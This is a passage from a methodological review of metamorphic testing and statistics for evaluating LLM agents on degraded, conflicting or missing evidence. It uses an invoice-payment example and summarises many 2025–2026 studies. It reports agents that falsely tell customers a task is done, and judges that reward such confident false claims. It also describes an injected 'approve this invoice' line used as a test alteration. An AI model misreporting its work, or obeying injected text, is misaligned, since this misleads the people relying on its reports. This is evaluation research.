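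StressWeb's results allow a rough check of how often actions failed. People needed 7.0 steps on the original sites. If 35% of actions fail and people repeat them until they work, they should need about 7.0/0.65, or 10.8 steps. They needed 10.3 with the failures, which therefore probably occurred about as often as intended.

### Checking that the task is still solvable

Many metamorphic relations assume the agent can still complete the task after the alteration. Graduate students completed every task in StressWeb, which is good evidence that the altered sites still worked. ToolMisuseBench has no such evidence for its tasks with rate limits or authorization failures. All three programs failed all of them, and the results do not show whether a better agent could have completed any.

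Kraishan made each fault occur only once, so the agent could always recover. He et al. gave agents false information in a simulated shop and airline, and accepted a test case only after finding a series of ordinary tool calls that would expose the falsehood before the agent had to rely on it. They also altered a task only if the same agent had already solved the original version. This removes tasks that were too hard from the start, but an agent can solve a task once by luck, so some of the later failures would have happened without the false information.

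If the relation requires the agent to abstain, the tester has to make sure that neither the remaining documents nor the model's memory supplies the answer. In one run by Iannillo and colleagues, an agent converted units without calling the conversion tool and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, so breaking that tool would not have removed the information. Invented companies and figures are safer than real ones because the model cannot have learned them in training.

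### Checking exposure

A test can show how an agent handles an altered item only if the agent receives that item. Iannillo and colleagues ran 450 tests with faults switched on, but no fault reached the agent in 55 of them. The agent called no tools in 29 of these, and in the other 26 the wrapper had selected an intermittent fault that never occurred. Task-completion scores fell by 60% across all 450 runs, and by 67% excluding these 55.

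How often an agent is exposed to a fault also depends on the type of fault. In Kraishan's experiment, timeouts occurred in 99% of the runs that were supposed to have one. Removing a particular tool took effect in only 71%, because in the other runs the agent never called that tool. Kraishan excluded the 226 of 1,920 runs in which the agent was not exposed to the fault.

Excluding runs in which the agent never meets the fault is reasonable, but it makes the comparison less fair. The agent's choices determine whether it meets the fault, so the remaining runs are not a random sample. An agent that avoids an unreliable tool for good reasons would have its best runs excluded, so it is better to report results both with and without these runs, as Iannillo and colleagues do.

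When sources contradict each other, the agent has to see both before relying on one. In the test with the blocked flight change, agents relied on the false success message in 101 of 141 runs. He et al. found that the agent had looked at the unchanged booking before relying on the message in 17 of those 101 runs, only afterwards in 27, and never in 57. Only the 17 runs show an agent disregarding a contradiction it had already seen. In the other 84, the agent trusted the message without checking first, which is a different fault and needs a different remedy.

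### Why two runs diverge

An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so one altered response can change the rest of the run. In an experiment reported in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the option that a web agent had chosen in its first step and ran the agent again. In the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28% of pairs, and the pages it reached in the two runs shared little more than half their words.

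Some of this divergence can be chance. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) stopped coding agents partway through a task, rebuilt the situation and let the same model continue from an identical history. Even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, one of the two models departed from its original actions in about half of these continuations, and the other did so in more than 90%.

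A tester therefore cannot compare two runs step by step and attribute every difference to the alteration. Replaying recorded tool responses doesn't help either, because once the runs diverge, the recorded responses no longer match the agent's calls. The tester has to use live tools or a simulator that can handle any call.

It helps to keep everything before the alteration identical. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) describes an experiment that saves the first part of a run and continues it in three ways: with the system intact, with one part broken, and with that part broken and then restored. If the restored version behaves like the intact one and the broken one doesn't, the broken part is the likely cause. The tester still needs several continuations of each kind to allow for chance. The result also applies only to that one opening, because an agent that started differently might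 never have reached the broken part.

### Grading severity

Testers grade the severity of faults to find out how much degradation an agent can handle. The simplest scale is the probability of a fault. In Gupta's scale, 5–10% of tool calls fail at the light level, 15–20% at the medium level and 25–30% at the heavy level. Other scales measure how much of a response is wrong or how far a button has moved.

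On some scales, a higher level adds new kinds of change. For altered requests, the light level that Gupta tested includes synonyms and reordered conditions, and the medium level adds distractions, paraphrases and corrections by the user. If an agent does worse at the medium level, the cause could be the larger number of changes or one of the new kinds.

Counting faults can also mislead. Iannillo and colleagues found that agents that met more faults in a run did not score lower. Most runs had a permanent fault from the first call, so the damage was done at the start, and agents that kept working ran into the same fault more often.

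A large falsehood can be easier for an agent to detect than a small one. If a tester changes a company's revenue from €40 million to €40 billion, a careful agent should notice the error. A change to €44 million may be impossible to notice without a second source. If testers measure severity only by the size of the error, agents may therefore appear to improve as the test becomes more severe.

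## What should stay the same and what should change

The effect of deleting a document depends on which documents remain, so the tester first has to work out which answers the altered evidence still allows. The tester can then derive the metamorphic relation from those answers.

### Which answers the evidence allows

Let E be the evidence an agent can obtain and A(E) the set of answers that fit it. Suppose E allows a single answer, and the tester alters E into E′. There are four cases:

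- **E′ allows the same single answer.** The output should not change.
- **E′ allows a different single answer.** The output should change to that answer.
- **E′ allows several answers.** The agent should abstain or ask for what is missing.
- **E′ contradicts itself.** No answer fits all of it, so the agent needs a good reason to rank one source above another. Without one, it should report the conflict.

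*When Knowledge Changes* (2026) applies a similar approach to retrieval-augmented generation, comparing a system's outputs across versions of a document collection that differ in controlled ways. If the original evidence allows several good answers, the output may vary as long as the altered evidence allows the same answers, so that A(E) = A(E′). De Zarzà and colleagues similarly define a change as meaning-preserving if the original and altered problems have the same correct solutions.

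*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives an example in which deleting evidence leaves several answers open. One passage names Mara Lin as the founder of the Cedar Museum, and another gives her birthplace. Asked for the founder's birth city, two systems answer "Bellhaven". Without the birthplace passage, the evidence still identifies the founder but not her birth city, so the agent should withdraw its answer. An agent trained with the paper's method kept its answer after a paraphrase in 92% of cases, but it responded correctly in only 69% of cases where an edit changed what the evidence supported.

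A set of tests needs some relations that require the output to stay the same and others that require it to change. An agent can satisfy every relation of the first kind by always repeating its earlier answer, and every relation that requires abstention by always abstaining.

*Database Repairs and Analytic Tableaux* defines a *repair* as a consistent version of a contradictory database that differs from the original as little as possible, and a *consistent answer* as one that holds in every repair. In one example, a rule says that only company C supplies a certain class of item, but the records show C supplying one such item and D supplying another. One repair deletes D's delivery, and the other removes D's item from the class. C's delivery is a consistent answer because it is in both repairs, but D's is in only one. An agent can therefore answer some questions from contradictory sources.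 If two delivery notes disagree about the driver's name but agree on the quantity, the agent can still pay the bill.

*Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* points out that adding information to a database can remove an answer that was consistent before. A tester therefore cannot assume that an agent that could answer from three documents should still answer when given a fourth.

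### One invoice, six alterations

Suppose a company has an agent handle its invoices and pays only for goods that it ordered and received. The order is for 100 units at £5 each. Two copies of a delivery note confirm that 100 units arrived, and the invoice is for £500, so the agent should pay £500. The tester then makes one change at a time:

| Change | What the company may owe | What the agent should do |
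|---|---|---|
| Remove one copy of the delivery note | £500 | Pay £500 |
| Remove both copies | Anything from £0 to £500 | Withhold payment and ask |
| Add a dated correction to 80 units | £400 | Pay £400 |
| Add an undated rival note saying 80 units | £400 or £500 | Report the conflict |
| Insert text urging approval | £500 | Pay £500 |
| Reorder the documents | £500 | Pay £500 |

**Removing one of two copies** of the same count removes no evidence, but some models treat copies as extra evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models with false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when given one news report, and 90% when given three identical reports from different outlets. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate rose from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant,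 and it accepted none of the claims when a note explained that the reports were reprints of a single story. The same note made no significant difference to phi4 or Llama 3.2.

The tester should therefore also try adding copies of a document, especially when documents conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating a claim from a less credible source was enough to reverse models' preference for a more credible one. Testers who work with existing documents may struggle to tell which are copies. Metales and colleagues built a detector that compares wording. It matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that a language model had rewritten.

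When both copies are removed, the agent should ask the warehouse what arrived, because the order shows only what the company wanted and the invoice shows only what the supplier claims to have delivered.

A dated correction has to state that it corrects the earlier note, because a second note for 80 units could record a second delivery. The tester has to write something like "Correction, 14 March: a recount found 80 units, not 100". Two documents still list 100 units and only one lists 80, so an agent that goes with the majority would wrongly pay £500.

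**If the rival note is undated**, nothing shows which count is right. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested a similar situation by giving agents two conflicting instructions of equal standing. In one scenario, the user's saved preferences name one server for deploying an application and the company's procedures name another. Neither choice is correct, so Pandey recorded which instruction the agent followed. In 89% of 1,383 runs with three open models, the agent did not mention the conflict. The experiment may exaggerate this silence, because in 98.8% of the runs in which a model called a tool, it wrote no text alongside the call.

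Pandey also moved the procedures closer to the task in the agent's context. This made all three models more likely to follow the procedures in conflicts over facts and over procedures. So even when neither choice is wrong, a tester can require that the agent reports the conflict and that the order of the documents doesn't determine its choice.

Adding a line such as "Urgent: approve this invoice today" should not change the payment, because the line is no evidence of how many units arrived. But the agent should pay £500 with or without the line, so this test cannot reveal an agent that obeys it. The tester should also add the line after removing both delivery notes. If the agent then pays with the line but not without it, the line probably caused the payment.

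**Documents reordered.** This test also works better when the evidence conflicts. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured how much the order of conflicting reports affected which one a model believed. The effect was 44 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B, 39 points in the opposite direction for InternVL3.5-14B, and close to zero for GPT-6 Sol. Before requiring the same output, the tester has to check that the order carries no information. In an undated email thread, for example, the order may be the only sign of which message came last. Similarly, *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) requires that the substance of the output stay the same when a document's format changes, which is reasonable only if the conversion preserves the content.

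### Comparing end states

The relations for the invoice concern what the agent has done by the end of the run, so its wording and the order of its steps can vary. Gupta defines a metamorphic relation for agents as a pair (φ, ψ), where φ transforms the task description and ψ gives the expected relation between the end states. In most cases ψ requires both runs to get the same result from a check v, which compares the end state with the starting state and returns 1 if the agent achieved the goal:

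v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀).

Here S₀ is the starting state, and S_f and S′_f are the end states of the source and follow-up runs. For a flight booking, v checks whether the reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name.

This definition needs some changes before it can handle degraded evidence. The transformation φ has to cover documents and tool responses as well as the task description. The equation also holds when both runs fail, so a tester who wants to catch such failures has to check at least one run separately. And when the right outcome changes, ψ has to say how. If p is the payment in the source run and p′ the payment after the correction from 100 units to 80, the relation is

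p′ = 0.8p.

A tester can apply this relation to thousands of invoices without knowing the correct payment for any of them, as long as each correction reduces the delivered quantity by a fifth. But an agent that never pays anything also satisfies the relation.

An agent that does nothing can score surprisingly well on real benchmarks too. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and checks the database at the end of each run. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. In some of them, the agent is supposed to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged. When both delivery notes are missing, the tester must therefore check both that the agent paid nothing and that it asked for proof of delivery.

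Checking a message means judging its wording again, but the tester can limit how much of the result depends on that. An invoice-review task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses known labels to check the system's decision on whether to flag an invoice and the type of discrepancy it reports. A language model judges only the written reason, which counts for 20% of the score. Similarly, a tester could give the agent a tool for withholding payment that requires a reason code, such as "no proof of delivery".

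An end state can also hide mistakes made along the way. An agent that pays £500, notices the correction and recovers £100 finishes with the same balance as one that paid £400 at once. If such mistakes matter, the end state should include the full list of payments. Zheng and colleagues describe NoD-DGMT, a method for detecting wasted effort in simulated household robots. It reports a violation when the planner produces a more efficient plan for an altered scene than it did for the original, because the first plan was then inefficient.

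### Graded relations

Some changes make a source more or less credible without showing which source is right. The tester then cannot name the correct answer but can say which way the agent's choices should shift. For instance, if a source's track record gets worse, the agent should not rely on it more.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by swapping the track records of two sources that disagree. One source supports answer A and the other supports answer B. In condition HL the source for A has the better record, and in condition LH the source for B does. The effect of the swap is

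Δ = Pr(B | LH) − Pr(B | HL),

the change in how often the model chooses B. A negative value means that a source gained influence when its record got worse.

None of the 12 models with a measurable result had a negative Δ on the main set of scenarios, so they all satisfied the relation, but their behavior differed widely. GPT-6 Sol followed the better record every time, for a Δ of 100 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 had a Δ of 33 points, and GPT-5.4 had a Δ of 6. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record in 99.5% of cases, but the swap had no effect on its choices.

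To catch a model that ignores track records, the tester has to set a minimum Δ, which takes judgement. When the sources differ only in their records and the model has to pick one, it has the best chance of being right if it always picks the source with the better record. A smaller Δ can be reasonable when other evidence favours the source with the worse record.

A source that carries no information gives a more exact test. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint from a source of stated accuracy r. If the source is equally likely to name any of the wrong options when it errs, Bayes' rule says that the hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

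ln(3r / (1 − r)).

This is zero when r is 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, and negative when r is lower, because the source is then wrong more often than a random guess. Yet the two models in this experiment, a Qwen and a Gemma, moved towards the suggested answer on average even when r was 25% or less. That shift is not justified if the model accepts the stated accuracy.

The tester must judge such results by what the model could have known. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source and stated that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. As the stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, the share of cases in which the source misled the model rose from 1% to 59% for Gemma and from 3% to 20% for Claude. The researchers knew that the answer was wrong, but a model told that a source is right 90% of the time has good reason to listen to it,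 so these results don't show that Gemma trusts sources too much.

For the invoice, the tester could present the rival note as a warehouse record in some runs and as an unsigned email attachment in others. The agent should report the conflict either way. If it sometimes accepts one version instead, payments of £400 should not be more common when the note is an unsigned attachment than when it is a warehouse record.

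### Where testers disagree

Many of these relations depend on what a company wants as well as on the evidence. For example, the two conflicting delivery notes both support a delivery of at least 80 units, so "the company owes at least £400" is a consistent answer in the database sense. If the agent pays the £400 straight away, the supplier doesn't have to wait for it over a £100 disagreement. But a part payment complicates the accounts, and a company may prefer to hold the whole invoice until someone has resolved the dispute.

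A tester can accept both an agent that pays nothing and reports the conflict and one that pays £400 and reports that the other £100 is in dispute. Paying £500 would still be a violation, and so would paying £400 without mentioning the conflict.

Researchers disagree in similar ways about questions that call for a web search. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) say that when search results conflict, a system should prefer current to outdated information, disregard false claims, and summarise genuine controversies neutrally. If a vague question has several compatible answers, the system should combine them. Cattan and colleagues note that other researchers have systems ask a clarifying question instead, so the same response could pass one team's test and fail another's.

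The models tested, from 2024 and 2025, behaved as expected in 59% to 68% of cases. Telling them which kind of conflict they faced raised this by 24 percentage points on average, which suggests that they could often respond correctly but failed to identify the kind of conflict. The largest problem was with controversies, where this information raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 36% to 88%.

Comparing end states doesn't remove these disagreements, because somebody still has to choose the target state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises τ-bench's database check for eliminating subjectivity in scoring, but only the comparison is objective. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the written policies in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found 17 places where they allow more than one defensible action. One airline rule forbids changes to basic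 economy flights, while another lets any customer upgrade to a better cabin. The policy does not say whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight.

Such gaps affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks. Three models succeeded in 37% of runs on those tasks and 51% on the rest. The success rate of GPT-5, the strongest model, was 32 points lower on the affected tasks, while the other two were each about 5 points lower. Cao argues that harder tasks should not hurt the strongest model most, so the target states are a likelier cause of the difference. This evidence is suggestive, but each model had only 28 runs on the affected tasks. A later version of the benchmark gives clearer evidence of the problem, because its maintainers allowed the upgrade workaround in one task and ruled it out in another without changing the policy.

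### What a written policy settles

A written policy can reduce several acceptable outcomes to one. If the company's policy is to pay for the lower quantity and dispute the rest when delivery notes disagree, the agent should pay £400 and report the dispute. A reconciliation task in *JobBench* (2026) has a rule of this kind. Only 10 of its 30 orders have scanned originals. For the other 20, the agent has to compare two company databases and follow a set ranking of which one to trust when they disagree.

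The policy is then part of the input, and the tester can alter it too. If the tester reverses the ranking of the two databases, the agent should switch to the other value wherever the databases disagree. But an agent may not follow even a clear policy. When Pandey stated which of two conflicting instructions took precedence, the two stronger models still broke the rule in 3–10% of runs. On conflicts over facts and procedures, the smallest model followed the favoured instruction less often than it had without the rule.

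A tester can sometimes avoid a disputed case by changing the tools. Cao found two ambiguities in τ²-bench's shop policy, including whether a failed attempt counts towards a limit of one change per order. Neither affected any task, because the shop's tools reject further changes once an order has been modified. The airline's tools allow more combinations of actions and leave the agent to enforce some of the rules.

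When no policy exists, finding out what it should be can be part of the task. The invoice-review task in *AppSci-Bench* withholds the rule for flagging invoices and all examples of several kinds of fault. The model that builds the review system has to get the rule from the customer. Inventing a plausible rule instead is a mistake, even if the rule turns out to work.

### Finding relations

Most testers still find metamorphic relations by hand. *NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual complaints: the work requires knowledge of the subject, testers write incompatible relations for the same program, and teams rarely reuse each other's relations. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes relations as "guessed, mined, or crowd-sourced", so nobody can be sure they are valid. It describes mathematical optimisation as a rare exception,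 because the theory supplies relations that testers can prove.

*NOETHER* extends this idea to other programs with a known mathematical structure. Experts describe the structure, including any symmetries, and an algorithm derives types of relation from it. Li and colleagues say the method doesn't cover web applications, among other things. An agent's work as a whole has little such structure, but parts of it do. For example, doubling the unit price on both the order and the invoice should double the payment.

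Language models can also propose relations. Zheng and colleagues describe a tool that found relations for software that simulates heat and fluid flow in safety design, including all 44 that experts had identified and 24 more. Other tools derive relations from manuals, tax law or existing tests. But in an early study of nine systems, many of ChatGPT's proposals were vague, unjustified or wrong. Zheng and colleagues warn that the main difficulty may shift from finding relations to checking them.

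Having a model check the proposals is risky. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) had human experts and a GPT model grade relations that ChatGPT had written. For several complex programs, the experts gave lower marks for correctness than the model did. The model gave full marks to a relation about how shifting the predictor values affects a regression model, but the experts judged it only partly correct because it oversimplified the effect on some coefficients.

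The tester can check many proposals for relations about evidence by working out A(E′) directly. In the invoice example, a short script can list every delivered quantity that fits the remaining documents and calculate the payment for each. People need to check the cases that depend on judgement. Cattan and colleagues had two annotators independently label each set of search results and discuss any disagreements before a third reviewed the result. If such a discussion doesn't settle what an agent should do, the tester can ask the company for a rule or accept more than one outcome.

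## Deciding whether an agent broke a relation

A tester can check a relation such as "the payment should fall by a fifth" by comparing two numbers in a ledger. To check "the agent should report the conflict", a person or a program has to read what the agent wrote. In both cases, one pair of runs is weak evidence, because the agent might have acted differently the second time even without the alteration. The tester therefore also needs a way to compare many runs.

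### Four kinds of checker

**Final-state checks** inspect the database, files or payments that the agent leaves behind. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* that someone has to build these checks for each task, which makes them hard to extend to new apps. Final-state checks also pass runs that reach the right state by the wrong steps. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, cites a finding by Cao, Driouich and Thomas that 27–78% of the successes reported on τ-bench involved a procedural violation, such as skipping a required policy check.

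**Normalised short answers** work when the agent has to finish with one value or a label from a fixed list. A script removes differences in format, so that "£500" and "500.00 GBP" count as the same answer. Cho and colleagues checked violations by hand and found that comparing outputs caused no false alarms in a task with three fixed labels, but many with free-text answers. However, the labels can hint at what to check. An agent that sees the reason code "no proof of delivery" may look for proof it would otherwise have forgotten, so the tester should offer the same list in every run and include codes that don't apply.

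**Text similarity** can handle differently worded answers but needs a cut-off. Cho and colleagues chose theirs after inspecting preliminary results, setting it to catch 75% of the real violations. The method also raises false alarms when two different answers are both right. For example, "son" and "successor" both correctly describe Charles II's relation to Charles I. Missed violations are more worrying in an agent's report, because "the company owes £400" and "the company owes £500" are almost the same sentence.

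**Language-model judges** read all or part of a run and decide whether it met the requirement. They can check almost any relation, but their mistakes are harder to predict than a script's.

### How often judges are wrong

Wang and colleagues collected 931 runs by agents operating phone apps and had graduate students label each as a success or a failure. Two students agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. The researchers then tried six judging methods, each with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. A method that showed the judge only the end of the run was among the weakest. A simple prompt with screenshots from the whole run did about as well as the most elaborate methods, or better. One model tended to fail good runs, while another tended to pass bad ones.

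A more recent judge, GPT 5.6-Terra, did better in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026). It agreed with people on 75 of 80 computer-use tasks, and it marked the other five as failed when people had passed them. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model labelled the kinds of error in agents' runs. It agreed with human annotators on 88.0% of decisions, while the annotators agreed with each other on 86.8%. Most of that agreement is easy to reach, because any given error is absent from most runs. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.54 and 0.47 respectively. The model was about as reliable as a second annotator, but the annotators did not agree with each other enough to be a very firm standard.

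Advani's results are much worse. Advani took customer-service runs from τ²-bench and looked for *false successes*, in which the agent tells the customer it has done something but the database shows it hasn't. These made up 36% of all failures. Five models judged a sample of false and true successes. Advani measured the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspect than a random true one, which is 50% for a judge that guesses. No judge got above 65%, even with the full task specification.

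The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. They rated runs with confident closing messages as more complete, regardless of what had happened. Hiding the closing message raised the score of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only from 58% to 64%. Advani also found that, among failed runs, the judges were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success.

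These figures are consistent with the others, because Advani chose runs that are hard to tell apart, and the judges saw a transcript but not the database. The models are also from 2024 and 2025. Some of the apparent errors may come from τ²-bench, since Cao found that some of its task policies allow more than one outcome. But the bias matters a lot for tests with missing information, because a judge that rewards confidence will tend to pass an agent that invents a figure and fail one that abstains. It is safer to give the judge the tool log and the end state, and to ask it a narrow question, such as whether the message mentions both delivery notes.

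*Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that testers should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported quality, and not merely print it alongside. The correction is simple. Suppose a judge passes a share r of good runs and a share f of bad ones. If p is the true share of good runs, the judge passes

q = rp + f(1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (r − f).

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, the judge passed 15 of the 80 tasks (q = 18.75%). It passed 75% of the good ones (r) and none of the bad ones (f). The formula gives p = 25%, which must match the human figure here because r and f come from the same 80 tasks. On new runs r and f may change, and they may differ most between clean and degraded inputs, so the tester should label a sample of each by hand.

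Judge errors also matter more when two runs are compared. If a judge is wrong on a random 10% of runs, it will report a difference in 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) of the pairs in which both runs were right.

### Measuring baseline disagreement first

The agent's own randomness has the same effect as the judge's. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two runs on the same input have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is again 18% for p = 0.9. An alteration that has no effect would therefore seem to break the relation on nearly a fifth of such tasks, just as chance can make a test seem to kill a mutant.

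Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this randomness with 60,000 runs on 500 coding tasks. They ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread. In two runs at that setting, the model wrote the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it searched a single file and failed, while in the second it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

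Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical spread in scores, a tester needs about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent to reliably detect a difference of 2 points, and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that about 54% of the variance in its agents' scores came from noise between runs rather than from how the researchers configured the agents.

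The tester has to measure this noise directly, on identical inputs. *SPRING-5* (2026), which measures how efficiently agents work with repaired tool documentation, first estimated noise from cases whose text happened to be unchanged, and concluded that one model was less than half as noisy as the other. In repeated runs of the same text, the ratio between runs ranged from 0.64 to 1.56 for one model and from 0.71 to 1.41 for the other, so the two were much more alike than the first estimate suggested.

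Testers can reduce the number of runs by repeating only the clean ones. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each baseline three times and most modified versions once, assuming that the modifications didn't change the amount of noise. Degraded inputs may well change it. An agent that always finds the annual report may behave much less predictably when the report is missing, so the tester should repeat some of the degraded runs too.

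With at least two runs per task in each condition, the tester can separate the alteration's effect from the agent's randomness. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, do this for the sequence of actions in a run. Let S₀₀ be the average similarity between two clean runs, S₁₁ between two altered runs, and S₀₁ between a clean and an altered run. They calculate

S₀₀ + S₁₁ − 2S₀₁

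for each task and test whether the average over all tasks is above zero. If the alteration has no effect, the expected value is zero however erratic the agent is. The similarity measure can compare which tools the agent used and in what proportions, or the order in which it used them.

A positive result shows that the agent behaved differently, which is not always a violation. For example, an agent whose search tool fails should take a different route. Raj and colleagues also propose a test for final outputs, but it checks whether the agent is perfectly consistent. Almost any agent fails that test even on identical inputs, so it cannot show whether an alteration made the agent less consistent.

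### Comparing the same tasks in two conditions

Suppose a tester runs an agent on each of 100 tasks twice, once with clean inputs and once with degraded ones, and a checker decides whether each run was right. A run is right if the agent does what the evidence calls for, which in a degraded run can mean abstaining.

| | Degraded run right | Degraded run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean run right** | 70 | 18 |
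| **Clean run wrong** | 4 | 8 |

The agent's success rate falls from 88% to 74%. In 78 tasks the result was the same both times, so the evidence of an effect comes from the other 22. If the alteration made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, for a split of about 11 to 11. *McNemar's test* measures how far the actual split of b = 18 and c = 4 departs from that:

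(b − c)² / (b + c) = 14² / 22 ≈ 8.9.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 8.9 or more about 0.3% of the time. With so few tasks, an exact calculation is safer. In 22 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least this uneven occurs 0.4% of the time. The drop of 14 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 23 points. The alteration therefore almost certainly did harm, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

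A tester who treated the two sets of runs as coming from different tasks would get a statistic of only 6.4. Pairing the runs by task helps because it removes the differences in difficulty between tasks.

McNemar's test detects only a net change. If 11 tasks had gone each way, the statistic would be zero, even if the alteration had caused many of those changes. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found a mild case of this with 150 requests that test whether a model writes the right tool calls. Over ten identical runs, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the requests changed from right to wrong or back at least once. Four neutral changes to the prompt moved average accuracy by no more than about 2 points, but they changed which requests the models got right. The paper's figures imply that two versions of the prompt gave different results in up to about 4% of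 matched runs. A tester can detect such changes by comparing the total number of disagreements with the number between two clean runs. If two clean runs disagree on 10 of the 100 tasks, 22 disagreements suggest that the alteration affects individual tasks, regardless of the direction of the changes.

Runs of the same task share its difficulty, so running 100 tasks five times in each condition does not give 500 independent pairs. The tester should first calculate each task's success rate in each condition, then average the differences across tasks.

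### Succeeding every time

An average can hide how often an agent fails on the same task. An agent that always solves half its tasks has the same success rate as one that solves every task half the time, but only the first is dependable on anything. The measure *pass^k* is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in cᵢ of m runs on task i, and there are N tasks, the estimate is

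pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task with 9 successes in 10 runs, pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%. In one of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, but its pass^5 was only 15.5%. The similarly named *pass@k*, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, was 52.9% for k = 5.

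For degraded inputs, pass^k is usually the more relevant of the two. If an agent withholds payment in nine out of ten runs when the delivery notes are missing, the company using it will still pay for many undelivered goods.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A test of an agent can also end without enough evidence to decide. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, makes this a verdict of its own. The tester sets a threshold θ for the success rate, runs the same test n times and calculates a confidence interval for the true rate. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above θ, fails if the whole interval is below θ, and is inconclusive otherwise. The interval is Wilson's, which works well for small samples. If p̂ is the observed success rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

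[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 45 successes in 50 runs, this gives an interval of about 0.79 to 0.96. A threshold of 0.85 lies inside that interval, so the test is inconclusive, although the agent succeeded in 90% of runs. At the same success rate, 100 runs are still too few, but with 200 runs the lower limit reaches 0.851 and the test just passes.

A set of tests fails if any test in it fails, so false alarms become more likely as the set grows. With 20 relations that all hold, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent. Bhardwaj therefore uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which for 20 tests compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

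Bhardwaj's rule for comparing an old version of an agent with a new one is that the new version fails only if the drop in performance is statistically significant and large enough to matter. But the suggested significance tests treat the two sets of runs as independent. When source and follow-up cases come in pairs, McNemar's test makes better use of the same runs.

### Stopping early

Repeated runs are expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that testing 50 scenarios 100 times each could cost $25,000 to $75,000 with a leading model. A *sequential test* reduces the number of runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping once it is strong enough to reach a decision.

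Suppose a tester wants to tell a success rate of 90% from one of 80%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of failing an agent whose rate is 90% and a 10% risk of passing one whose rate is 80%. The test keeps a running score that starts at zero:

1. After a success, add ln(0.8/0.9), which is −0.118.
2. After a failure, add ln(0.2/0.1), which is 0.693.
3. Stop and pass the agent if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25.
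4. Stop and fail the agent if the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89.
5. Otherwise, run the agent again.

An agent that succeeds every time passes after 20 runs, and one that fails every time is rejected after 5. The test takes about 54 runs on average, whether the true success rate is 90% or 80%. A standard test with a fixed number of runs needs about 102. Bhardwaj's example gives 52 and 34 runs for the sequential test and 109 for the fixed one, but those figures do not follow from the paper's formulas. Its formula for the fixed test gives 190 because it includes a factor of two that belongs in a comparison of two samples.

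The sequential test takes longest when the true rate lies between the two values. At about 85%, it needs around 80 runs on average, and some tests will need more than 102, so the tester should set a limit and call the result inconclusive if the test reaches that limit. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every batch and stopping at the first significant result is not a substitute, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm.

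### What remains of the oracle problem

More runs reduce the influence of chance, but they don't correct a mistake in the test. A violation can still be a false alarm for three reasons.

**The alteration was invalid.** The tester accidentally changed evidence that should have stayed the same, or left a copy of a fact that should have been removed. Invalid alterations were the main cause of the false alarms in LLMORPH's results.

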